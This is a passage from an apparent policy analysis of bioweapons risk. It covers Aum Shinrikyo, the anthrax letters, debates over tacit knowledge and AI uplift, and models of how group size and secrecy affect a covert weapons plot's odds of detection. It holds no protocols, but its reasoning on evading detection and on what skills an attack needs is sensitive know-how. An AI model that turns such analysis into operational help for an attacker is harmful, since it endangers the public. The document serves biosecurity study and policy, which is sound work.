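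The evidence for this view is much better for chemistry than for biology. Nothing suggests that Aum's last biological attempt came closer to working than its first. Retries help an attacker who can tell what went wrong, but Aum could not. Endo blamed the equipment that spread the material, others blamed the bacteria, and even the researchers who interviewed the survivors could not settle the question. Danzig and colleagues note that chemists can check their product quickly, while the potency of a biological agent is much harder to judge. As a rule of thumb, they think a maker of conventional bombs needs days, a chemist weeks, a biologist months and a nuclear terrorist years.

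But Aum turned to sarin because biological weapons were too difficult, and it still killed about 20 people in two attacks. A weapon's difficulty therefore reduces the total harm only by the difference between the harm that weapon would have done and the harm done by the one the group uses instead. If Aum would otherwise have carried out an anthrax attack on the scale Asahara wanted, that difference may have been thousands of lives.

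Policing also contributed to the failure. Danzig and his co-authors describe the Japanese police as remarkably lax, and they found no sign that fear of punishment ever made the leaders stop wanting these weapons. Even so, arrests for an unrelated land fraud stopped the biological work for more than a year. The cult's five years of effort consisted of a few shorter bursts, and nobody can say what it would have learned without the interruptions.

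### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counts seven letters, five deaths and 17 other people who fell ill. Peter Bergen of the think tank New America writes in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that the FBI eventually held Bruce Ivins solely responsible. Ivins was a government researcher on biological weapons with access to high-security laboratories. He died in 2008, before any trial.

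Not everyone accepts that conclusion. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the science behind the investigation. It found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, and that the Justice Department had overstated the genetic link between the letters and a flask that Ivins kept. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's evidence and took no position on whether he was guilty.

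If the FBI was right, Ivins alone killed people with a biological agent, which Aum's whole programme failed to do. That is a serious problem for any claim that such killing takes a large team. But his employer had provided the laboratory and the organism, and he had spent years working beside other specialists. An insider can work alone because many other people have already contributed, lawfully and without knowing what their work would lead to.

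The size of a group is therefore a poor guide to its chances unless we also know what resources its members can use at an institution. Ivins's ability to carry out an attack does not make one easier for a novice outside the laboratory. For an insider, the barriers of skill, equipment and money largely disappear, leaving the person's own unwillingness and the chance that a colleague notices. If the FBI named the wrong man, the attack still shows that someone with access to the right material could kill with it, but it is much weaker evidence that one person did so alone.

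The letters are weaker evidence about mass-casualty attacks. They killed five people, and a lone expert might not have been able to kill thousands, since a larger attack might need skills that a small one does not. The death toll also doesn't establish the most the sender could have done, because nobody knows how many people the sender wanted to kill. Deaths are also a narrow measure of the harm. Bergen argues that the letters strongly influenced President George W. Bush and his advisers, who saw them as a sign that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction inside the United States. In his account, fear of terrorists with such weapons helped lead the country to war in Iraq.

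### Why attacks are rare

Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience to find out why so few people have used biological weapons. They told her that the weapons are hard to make and also bad for most purposes. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and vaccinating their own side first may reveal the plan. Someone with a political goal can nearly always do better with a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyber attack.

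The death tolls support her view. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. Bergen, who makes this comparison in CTC Sentinel, also points to the Islamic State, which had some 30,000 fighters and at one point could tax more people than live in New York City, but produced only crude chemical weapons. He lists three plots since 2003 to use the poison ricin, in Britain, Germany and India, none of which led to an attack. In the Indian case, police arrested the suspect before any attack, so policing as well as difficulty may partly explain these failures.

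Biological weapons suit a group that wants to end the world better than they suit most others. Aum did not need to spare bystanders, and its members expected to survive an apocalypse that killed everyone else. But Bleek reports that after repeated failures, even Asahara decided the United States had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

A lack of willing attackers could explain the record even if the work were fairly easy. At the rate Transformer gives, American universities have trained a little under 250,000 new biology PhDs since 2001, and none of them is known to have carried out a fatal biological attack. How much can be inferred about their intentions depends on how many of them could have done it. Two of the experts Olvera consulted estimated how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the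 number at 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and higher with private companies included. Michael Montague, a biologist, started from a larger population but made stricter assumptions about skill, equipment and unsupervised access to a laboratory, and estimated 40 to 70.

The gap affects how much we can infer from the lack of attacks, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 8,000 people, the middle of Sharkey's range, could have carried out such an attack at any time in the past 25 years, and none did. That makes 200,000 person-years without an attack. If more than about 15 in a million capable people attacked each year, the chance of at least one attack by now would be above 95%. So on Sharkey's estimate, the lack of attacks is good evidence that very few capable people want to carry one out. With 55 people, the middle of Montague's range, the same reasoning rules out only annual rates above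 about 2,200 in a million, or 1 in 460. On his estimate, the lack of attacks is weak evidence about what people want, because hardly anyone could have carried one out.

Righetti guesses 0.3 attempts a year per million capable people for those with a PhD in laboratory biology, which is far below both limits. The record is consistent with his guess but is not enough to confirm it.

### Ability and motive

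Few biologists become attackers, but that is reassuring only as long as an attack requires a biologist. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that mass killing needs both ability and motive, and that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, discipline, a promising career and a lot to lose, all of which the typical would-be mass murderer lacks. Amodei fears that AI will break this pattern by providing the skill, and that a "disturbed loner" will eventually use it.

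Amodei treats Ivins and Aum as rare exceptions who had both ability and motive, along with Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent letter bombs for nearly 20 years. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability. That is plausible for Aum but doubtful for Ivins and Kaczynski. Kaczynski chose bombs, and if Ivins sent the anthrax letters, nobody knows whether he ever wanted to start an epidemic. The evidence fits equally well with the idea that neither man wanted to use a contagious agent.

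Bergen and Swati Pandey studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks between 1993 and 2005. All of the masterminds had university degrees, and more than half of the whole group had attended university, with engineering the most popular subject. Amodei replies that this is consistent with a negative correlation between ability and motive, because if only capable people can carry out a major attack, the attackers will be capable whatever the correlation in the general population. A study of people who succeeded cannot show how many others had the motive but not the skill. He expects that if attacks no longer required skill, many less able people would begin to carry them out, as they already do with crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings.

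Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that people may not use the ability even if they have it. Disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a project that takes months. Biological weapons may also put them off because attackers could infect themselves, specific victims are hard to target, and the weapons do not suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. He observes that methods of murder seem to follow fashions. Serial killers were common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shooters later, with no change in technology to explain the shift. He responds that this is weak protection, since motives can change for any reason or none, some terrorists will spend a long time preparing for a cause, and a single successful attack could be enough.

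The point about fashion supports both sides. If violent people mostly copy one another, they may not consider a biological attack for decades after it becomes possible. But the first successful attack could inspire others, and the years without one would have given no warning. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as the means become widely available. His claim is about the total risk across millions of people over several years.

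A loner would probably be most likely to fail through lack of patience. Righetti's estimates suggest that most people who start such a project would give up within months. Amodei's worry applies better to an organised group. Aum had the motive, the money and the stamina to keep going after years of failure, but most obviously lacked expertise. Its secrecy also limited its skill, because the leaders could not consult outsiders. An AI system that answers technical questions might have made it easier for them to get help while staying secret, at least if its provider did not notice what they were asking. It could have helped less with the leaders' habits of setting impossible deadlines and misleading their own guru about how the work was going.

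Militant groups' use of AI so far is closer to Olvera's account. Bergen describes a July 2026 study in which Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but not to pursue weapons of mass destruction. Olvera argues that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyber attacks easier, so it may not make biological weapons any more attractive by comparison. This argument works best for attackers who choose the most practical weapon available, and is less reassuring about those who specifically want to kill as many people as possible.

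### What a handful of cases can show

People have read too much into these cases before. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attacks, several prominent Americans predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years later, no mass-casualty biological attack had occurred. The forecasters may have overestimated terrorists' ability to carry out such an attack or their desire to do so, but we can't tell which from the absence of an attack.

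Some attempts may also be missing from the record. The authorities did not notice Aum's 1990 release, and the investigation after 1995 concentrated on the sarin attacks because those had killed people. If the cult had given up after its biological failures instead of turning to chemical weapons, few outsiders might have heard of those failures. Other groups may have tried, failed and kept it secret. If so, the work is even harder than the known cases suggest, since more attempts have failed, but more groups have also wanted to carry out such attacks. A successful mass-casualty attack would be much harder to miss, although officials might at first mistake it for a natural outbreak.

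Both technology and policing have changed since 1995. Amodei believes that a group would now need substantially less skill than Aum did, and Danzig said at his report's launch that synthetic biology had raised the risk from small groups. But in the 2012 report, Danzig and his colleagues also judged that authorities had tightened controls on dangerous organisms, and that a group would find it harder to build a plant as large as Aum's without attracting police attention. Aum's failure is therefore a poor guide to how a group starting today would fare, and it is unclear whether such a group would find the task easier or harder than Aum did.

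Even a perfect record of past attacks would leave a lot of uncertainty, because the rate of rare events takes a long time to measure. In Righetti's model, lone attackers release a virus about 0.0087 times a year without AI help and 0.069 times a year with it. If attacks are independent of one another, the chance of 25 years without an attack is about 80% at the lower rate and 18% at the higher one. Such a period would therefore be some evidence for the lower rate, but it would not rule out the higher one, which is about eight times as high. If AI raised the rate to the higher figure tomorrow, there would still be about a 71% chance of no attack in the next five years.

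## Tacit knowledge in weapons work

Aum Shinrikyo had money, equipment and several years, yet its attempts to make biological weapons failed. One explanation is that the cult lacked tacit knowledge, which is harder to buy than equipment. Scholars have made a similar argument about nuclear weapons.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) draws on the historical record and bomb designers' recollections to argue that designing a nuclear weapon takes knowledge that people have but that words, equations and diagrams leave out. If all design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, part of the knowledge needed would be lost even though the documents survived. Nuclear weapons would then be "uninvented", in an important though qualified sense, because anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent some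 of the work.

The same two authors wrote in The Independent that the Manhattan Project's physicists had badly misjudged the task of designing the first bomb. The physicists expected the main difficulty to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller, another physicist, not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

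Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found similar overconfidence among people who had worked on biological weapons. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she recalls asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could produce an anthrax weapon. He first said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work from beginning to end, and at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would need to know. By the end he had changed his mind, and former American weapons scientists did the same. Her story is a good reason to distrust a specialist's first impression that a task is easy. But going through a task stage by stage can also mislead, because of the multiple-stage fallacy that Righetti warned about.

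### Why a protocol fails at a new site

In her 2014 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle to making a biological weapon comes after people obtain the organisms and equipment, when they have to learn to use them. She thinks analysts misjudge these weapons because they borrow their method from nuclear weapons. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so it makes sense to ask who can get them. The organisms and equipment for a biological weapon have civilian uses and are easier to obtain, so many people conclude that the weapon must be easy to make.

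The main example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is Stepnogorsk, a plant in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union produced an anthrax weapon. A Russian institute had designed the weapon, and the plant received extensive written protocols and samples, but its staff still could not produce it. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the protocol to the plant's equipment, staff and surroundings took another three years of experiments. According to the paper, achieving production took five years, and the plant's final weapon differed from the original. The paper reports that a Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers' help on site.

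She gives two reasons why the documents were not enough. A protocol contains only what its writers managed to put into words, and they may not have noticed some of the habits that made their experiments work. It also describes work in one particular laboratory. Scientists who follow it elsewhere may have to relearn parts of the work, even with the same materials, because living organisms are especially sensitive to changes in their surroundings.

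Besides communal knowledge, Ouagrham-Gormley's article describes personal and organisational knowledge. Personal knowledge comes from years of individual practice, and some of it is unconscious. Two people who work side by side for months may pass on an important habit without either noticing. Organisational knowledge includes an institution's shared practices and ways of reasoning, and how it divides and connects its work. She argues that each of the three kinds contains something the others lack, that repeating past work requires all three, and that no individual can have them all.

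Secrecy makes this knowledge harder to build up. According to her book, people learn from one another when they work close together, move between teams and feel safe admitting mistakes. Soviet managers instead limited contact between parts of their covert programme so that no one would know too much, and this repeatedly caused trouble when they moved from small quantities to large ones. A small group working in one room avoids that problem, but like Aum it can't ask outsiders for help or hire freely.

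Even excellent civilian scientists needed a long time to learn weapons work. Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s, began with leading virologists from Novosibirsk, who spent about five years learning it even though specialists from another institute trained them. Former members of the American programme told her they needed about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough. She also considers the expertise specific to each organism, so a group that switches organisms has to start again. Danzig and colleagues treated Aum's changes of agent as a sign of dangerous persistence, but on her account the cult also lost much of what it had learned with each change.

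### The standards of a state programme

Stepnogorsk was a factory for a military weapon. Armies want weapons that they can make in quantity and store, and that work as planned. A small group may accept a much cruder weapon that it uses once. Some of the five years at Stepnogorsk therefore went into meeting a standard that a small group would not have to meet. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, another case study of a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, also concerns a "militarily useful" weapon, which it finds takes more than money, recipes and equipment to make.

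But the plant also had a state's budget, trained staff, the right samples, full written instructions and help from the designers, who came in person. A small group would be slowed by lacking these advantages but helped by having a lower standard to meet, and nobody knows which matters more. The five years are therefore not an estimate of how long a small group would take. The case is better evidence for the narrower claim that full documentation does not make a complex biological process easy to repeat, even for professionals.

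An attacker who settles for a lower standard usually does less harm. For example, an attack that skips large-scale production will often be closer to the anthrax letters than to a mass-casualty attack. The main exception is a disease that spreads from person to person, because the number of victims depends much less on how much material the attacker made. Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence about production and delivery is therefore stronger for weapons that do not spread by themselves than for the epidemics in Righetti's model, but her evidence about adapting a protocol applies to both.

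Stepnogorsk and Vector also succeeded eventually, which suggests that missing tacit knowledge causes delay more than permanent failure. A delay of several years is inconvenient for a state but may end a small group's plans. If the pattern of persistence that Righetti estimated continued, fewer than 2% of attackers who put in a month would last five years. A tool that cut the time needed from five years to one would leave about five times as many people still trying at the end, even if it made nobody more determined.

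### Whether the knowledge can be put into words

Brent and McKelvey reject the assumption that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia explains their reasoning in a blog post, *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). By their definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone has put it into words. They divide what looks like a single mysterious talent into separate capabilities, which they call "elements of success" and which range from acquiring materials to carrying out technical procedures. They argue that an AI model could describe each of them.

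Brent and McKelvey's main case is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian extremist who made explosives and built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training and relied heavily on what he found online, yet he took the project from the first idea to a working device. He kept notes, partly as a record for himself and partly as a guide for others. They show that besides following instructions, he had to choose between alternatives, work around practical limits and deal with unexpected problems, all of which require the kind of judgment that people often call tacit. Brent and McKelvey maintain that his chemistry was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used in work with animal viruses.

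Brent and McKelvey also cite earlier efforts to document how scientists construct pathogens as evidence that text can convey such work. They questioned three AI models from 2024 about producing a virus in the laboratory and judged that the models could guide a user through it accurately.

The Breivik case is a good counterexample to the claim that nobody can do difficult technical work without training or a teacher. But he practised, failed and adjusted for a long time, and may well have built up his own tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi would call this reinvention. On that reading, written information and persistence can sometimes replace an apprenticeship, but the learner still has to develop the skill through practice. We also can't infer from this case how often this works, because Breivik became known by succeeding and nobody knows how many people read the same sources and gave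 up.

Chemistry may also be a poor guide to biology, because a complex chemical process can be predictable, while a simpler biological process may give different results from one day to the next. Chemists also get the quicker feedback that Danzig and colleagues described, which helps someone who learns by trial and error, as Breivik did. Brent and McKelvey's argument would be stronger with a case of an untrained person doing comparably difficult biological work alone.

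Their test of the AI models is also incomplete, because accurate instructions don't guarantee a successful experiment. Ouagrham-Gormley would regard even perfect instructions as explicit rather than tacit knowledge, and Stepnogorsk had received extensive protocols from the weapon's own designers. A model has one advantage over those documents because it can answer questions, but laboratory trials would be needed to show whether that is enough for an experiment to succeed.

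Part of the dispute is again about what "tacit knowledge" means. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, which covers knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Brent and McKelvey's argument is strong for knowledge that nobody has yet formulated but weak for knowledge that nobody can formulate.

Tests of AI systems tend to have the same limit. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with two open-weight models, includes a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The questions were meant to be obscure to outsiders, and answering some of them would require knowing people in the field or tracking down a paper's authors. Every model that OpenAI tested scored above 63%, the level of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus.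 These results are impressive, but a multiple-choice question can only test knowledge that somebody has already put into words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits AI systems with only "some kinds" of tacit knowledge.

People's interests may also affect which definition they prefer. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, wrote that the content and importance of tacit knowledge are always open to debate, and that the disagreements correspond to social interests. For example, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes how leading synthetic biologists promoted their field as a form of engineering that would make special skill unnecessary, which was exactly the outcome government officials feared. If skill still mattered, both the field's promise and the danger of misuse were smaller. Biosecurity organisations and scholars of tacit knowledge also have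 stakes in the question, so it helps to ask about particular skills instead.

### Which skills an attack needs

An earlier paper, *Bioweapons proliferation*, argued that existing ideas of tacit knowledge were inadequate for assessing threats or making policy. Jia and colleagues at SecureBio try to improve on them, and first separate three kinds. "Weak" tacit knowledge is judgment that people could write down but often don't, or that is hard to find. "Somatic" knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily skill. Communal knowledge belongs to groups, though Jia and colleagues think it can still consist of the other two kinds.

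They then argue that these categories matter less for risk than how long a skill takes to learn and whether a harmful outcome depends on it. A bodily skill may be impossible to describe yet take only a few days to learn, while some expert judgment takes years to develop and may not be needed to cause harm. They arrange laboratory skills along a spectrum from routine execution to expert judgment.

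| Skill | Time to learn, according to SecureBio |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures that have documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a protocol to different equipment, scale or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

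Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but argue that people lump it together with basic laboratory skill, which makes the overall barrier look higher than it is. They note that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems. They also say that training materials are easy to find and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error.

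The figures show that ordinary people can learn basic laboratory skills. They are weaker evidence about someone who learns alone and in secret, because degree students have teachers, working equipment and classmates who have made the same mistakes. Still, they show that a large and growing population already has the basic skills needed to get past the first few rows of the table.

Olvera takes the opposite view, based on her interviews with experienced biologists, who compare their field to plumbing or surgery. She writes that students can need more than 50 attempts to learn even to move small amounts of liquid accurately, and that a novice who spoils a sample may not know why. One reader with laboratory experience replied that this exaggerated the skill needed for most of the work, and that first-year chemistry courses teach students to spot some of the errors she describes. An online comment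 is weak evidence, but it shows that people who have done such work disagree about it. Olvera's figure is compatible with SecureBio's table, because a student can make 50 attempts at a short task in a few days.

Ouagrham-Gormley and SecureBio disagree mainly about whether an attacker would need the skill of adapting a protocol to a new site. Their accounts of how long that skill takes to learn are closer than they first appear. The staff at Stepnogorsk spent three years adjusting a protocol to their site, and SecureBio's table gives months to years. Ouagrham-Gormley holds that any protocol has to change when it moves to a new place, so every attacker would need this skill. SecureBio holds that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. Researchers could test this by sending harmless protocols to laboratories that had never used them. If most protocols worked at most sites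 with only small errors, SecureBio would be right about the skill required.

Even then, SecureBio would have to show that the simplest route leads to large-scale harm. A list of skills for producing a pathogen does not cover the later stages of making a weapon. According to Ouagrham-Gormley's article, the American and Soviet programmes both had contamination problems they could not always solve. The later stages matter less for a contagious disease, so each side may be right about a different kind of attack.

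### Telling good advice from bad

Ouagrham-Gormley argues that novices cannot judge the advice AI gives them, because its protocols and troubleshooting suggestions can contain serious errors that only a specialist would notice. AI would therefore be more useful to specialists than to novices, who need the help more, but even specialists have to test its advice in the laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI models in a 2025 laboratory trial often gave novices incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. This weakens the case for tacit knowledge as a lasting barrier. If some novices failed because the advice was wrong, better advice might have helped them, and the same analysis found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

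A simple calculation shows why accuracy matters so much. Suppose that a project depends on ten separate pieces of advice and that one uncorrected error spoils it. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, a novice who catches no errors has an 11% chance of getting through, while someone who catches half of them has a 35% chance. With an adviser who is right 99% of the time, the chances are 90% and 95%. The ability to judge advice is worth a great deal when the adviser is unreliable and very little when the adviser is nearly always right. (These are the chances of getting correct advice, and the person still has to carry it out.)

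Novices can also learn from results, because a visible failure shows them that something went wrong, even if they don't know what. SecureBio thinks that people can learn to recognise common failures within weeks or months. Olvera answers that somebody in an improvised laboratory would often "not know what they didn't know" and might be puzzled by a failure for weeks. An adviser also depends on what the novice reports. A novice who hasn't noticed a faint smell or a change in colour won't mention it, and even the best adviser may then give the wrong diagnosis. Cameras could help with some of this, and Olvera expects AI systems to give feedback on laboratory work through video.

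### An adviser in place of a team

Communal knowledge might be the hardest kind for AI systems to replace, because it arises between people who work together. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports an argument by Collins and Thorne that small, closed groups of experts form collective tacit knowledge through conversation, and that language models cannot currently access it. Their example is how scientists decide which papers to take seriously. A weapons team's knowledge would be even harder to access, since its members would have strong reasons not to publish it.

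*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), however, offers some evidence that language models can uncover knowledge that experts cannot fully explain. The study used models to find patterns in experts' decisions, describe the patterns in plain language and pass them on to novices. But the method needs a record of what the experts did. Such records may be plentiful for decisions people make on a computer but scarce for the way they handle a fragile sample, and a covert team would leave hardly any.

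However, a new group may not need the old team's knowledge. The team at Stepnogorsk developed a different weapon from the original, which suggests that people can reach a similar goal using their own knowledge. Some communal knowledge also exists only because a project divides its work. Specialists have to learn each other's vocabulary and habits, and work goes wrong when one person hands it to another. Someone who works alone avoids these handovers but has less time and fewer skills than a team. An AI system that knows something about every stage could make up for some of the missing skills, and could help a small team of specialists understand each other.

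An AI adviser could not work beside the staff in the laboratory, as the visiting designers did at Stepnogorsk. We could learn more about AI from this case if we knew how freely the plant's staff could question those designers before the visit. If they could ask whatever they liked and still failed, an adviser who was always available would probably not have been enough. If secrecy kept them from asking, some of the delay came from a lack of answers, and a good adviser might have shortened it. Communications technology may already have begun to shorten such delays. Revill and Jefferson argue that its development has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

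Automated laboratories could also reduce the need for skill, because everyone who uses a machine can draw on the knowledge of the people who built it. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to make expertise easier to transfer eventually. At present, specialists have to recalibrate these systems for each new kind of work.

*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a recent example, AutoDNA, built by scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its users ask for an experiment in ordinary language, and AI agents plan it and run the instruments. People still set up the laboratory, prepared its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations did not involve cells or animals, and Turner points out that they do not show that novices could do dangerous work with such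 a system. If laboratories like this become common, what customers can do will depend less on their own skill and more on which requests the owners accept. Olvera doubts that any legitimate automated laboratory would carry out the most dangerous steps, but she assumes proper regulation, which is not yet in place.

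## Team size, facilities and the chance of being caught

A covert group that lacks a skill can recruit someone who has it. Each new member adds labour and know-how, but is also one more person who might inform on the others, boast to a friend or make a careless purchase. Co-ordination also takes more time, because the number of working relationships to maintain rises from one in a group of two to 45 in a group of ten and 1,225 in a group of fifty.

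### A simple model of leaks

Suppose that each member has the same chance, q, of exposing the plan in any year, and that members act independently of one another. A group of n people then stays secret for t years with probability:

(1 − q)^(nt)

Nobody knows the right value of q for a group planning an attack. The table uses 1% and 5% purely as illustrations.

| Members | One year, q = 1% | Five years, q = 1% | One year, q = 5% | Five years, q = 5% |
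|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 61% | 60% | 8% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 8% | 0.0003% |

A group's risk of being caught depends only on its number of members multiplied by the years they work, so ten people working for one year run the same risk as two people working for five. Recruiting can lower the risk if it shortens the project enough, but going from two people to ten would have to cut the time by more than four fifths, which is unlikely when the founders also have to train the newcomers.

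The best size for a group depends on how reliable its members are, because a larger group has more skill but also more people who might talk. In an invented example, a project takes two years and, if nobody talks, two people have a 1% chance of completing it, ten have a 10% chance and fifty have a 40% chance.

| Members | Chance of success if nobody talks | Overall chance, q = 1% | Overall chance, q = 5% |
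|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 40% | 14.6% | 0.2% |

When members are reliable, the largest team has the best odds. When they are less reliable, the team of ten does best, and the team of fifty does worse than the team of two.

Some groups are far more loyal than others, so their members' chances of leaking are not independent. If half of all ten-person groups never leak, and each member of the other half has a 10% chance of leaking every year, the average is still 5%. But about 50% of the groups would last five years, instead of 8%, and nearly all of those would be the loyal ones. The inner circle of Aum Shinrikyo, about a dozen people who kept going for five years, may have been one of these loyal groups. Members of the same group also differ. Founders tend to start with people they trust, so a specialist they recruit only for skill is probably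 a bigger risk than the average member. Leaks can also come in clusters, as when one arrest frightens several people into talking.

The formula also leaves out discovery by neighbours, suppliers or the police. If outsiders have a 20% chance each year of finding the group, whatever its size, the chance that a pair with q at 1% lasts five years falls from 90% to 30%. For very small groups, outside detection may therefore matter much more than informers.

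### How often people talk

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to measure the leak rate to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. He used three real scandals: the US National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users (up to 30,000 people over 6 years), the Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated (6,700 people over 25 years), and misleading forensic evidence at the FBI (500 people over 6 years). He assumed the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal came out. That gave a rate of about 4 in a million per person per year for the first two and 245 in a million for the third. He concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable.

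The same rates imply that small groups hardly ever leak. Even at the highest of the three, fifty people would have a 94% chance of keeping a secret for five years. But Grimes meant his rates as lower bounds. He counted the whole staff of an agency or department, and counting more people as sharing a secret lowers the estimated rate for each of them. If only the 28 hair analysts at the centre of the FBI scandal knew about the problem, his method gives a rate of about 0.44%. At that rate, the chance for fifty people falls to 33%, though two people would still have a 96% chance.

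Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that a few exposed cases can't show how often conspiracies fail, because nobody can count the ones that stayed secret. He also objects to treating the size of an institution as the size of a conspiracy. He cites an earlier critic, Dentith, who pointed out that people can take part in a conspiracy without knowing it. Dentith also noted that the people who exposed these three scandals had discovered them and were not conspirators.

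Hagen's other main objection is that a leak is often not enough. In 2006 a technician alleged that the telephone company AT&T was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, and two agency employees also raised the alarm. Little happened until Edward Snowden produced proof in 2013.

These objections push the estimate in different directions, since leaving out conspiracies that stayed secret overstates how often people talk and counting whole agencies understates it. Authorities can also ignore signs of a weapons programme, as when Japanese police collected samples after one of Aum's releases and nobody tested them for years. Still, police have a stronger reason to follow up a tip about a planned massacre than newspapers have to pursue a complaint about an official programme. Many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, as Hagen notes, and an attacker needs it only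 until the attack.

Grimes's model also has mathematical problems. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* relays a critic's charge that a basic error at the start throws off the whole model. One error is that Grimes uses the chance of at least one leak in a year, which can't exceed 1, as the average number of leaks, which can. His formula therefore gives any group at least a 37% chance of keeping a secret for a year, however large and indiscreet the group is. For fifty people with q at 5%, it gives 40%, compared with 8% in the simple model above.

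In some of his scenarios, the chance that a conspiracy has already failed also falls as its members die, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which reuses the model, corrects this error but keeps the first. Neither error makes much difference for small groups with low leak rates.

### The record of people acting alone

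If small groups leak less, they should complete a larger share of their plots, and *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* offers some evidence that they do. The study, by the University of Maryland terrorism research consortium START, examined 458 cases from 1990 to 2011 that involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) agents. Lone actors and autonomous cells (small groups with no ties to a larger organisation) made up 14% of the perpetrators. About 51% of their cases led to an attack, compared with 42% for formal terrorist organisations.

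A lower risk of leaks could explain the difference, but so could simpler plans. Ackerman and Pinson (2014) found in *An Army of One* that lone actors' plots and attacks had been cruder, smaller and less frequent than those of formal organisations. Lone actors also seemed to choose plans that matched their abilities, and easier plans are more likely to be completed. The databases may also miss loners who gave up without telling anyone, which would inflate the success rate for loners. Ackerman and Pinson still consider lone actors a genuine threat, at least as a source of mass disruption.

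START's more recent *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025) concludes that violent non-state actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. It describes sophisticated biological cases as extremely uncommon and finds them only in crimes involving insiders. This fits the trade-off between skill and secrecy. People who act alone have no partner to betray them, but they usually attempt less, and the exceptions could draw on an institution's resources.

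### How secrecy gets in the way of learning

A large group can reduce leaks by telling each member only part of the plan, but this slows the team's learning, as the Soviet programme's troubles showed. Ouagrham-Gormley writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that most covert programmes also start with little or no relevant expertise, and a group that hides its purpose can't fully describe its problem to an outside expert.

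The fear of discovery also interrupts work. Ouagrham-Gormley cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum as evidence that a coming inspection or police activity can lead a programme to stop for a while, move its equipment and perhaps destroy documents and stocks. Interruptions are particularly damaging in biology because organisms are sensitive to changes in their surroundings. She therefore wants the Biological Weapons Convention to include on-site inspections, which could disrupt a covert programme even if they failed to catch it. She also supports export controls because they force a programme to buy from several sources and then do extra research to make mismatched equipment work together.

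Delay also increases the risk of leaks. If each of ten people has a 5% chance of leaking the secret in a given year, each extra year cuts the chance of staying secret by 40%. However, much of Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from state programmes. International inspectors deal with governments, so interruptions to a small group's work would have to come from police, suppliers or people nearby.

### Laboratories and suppliers

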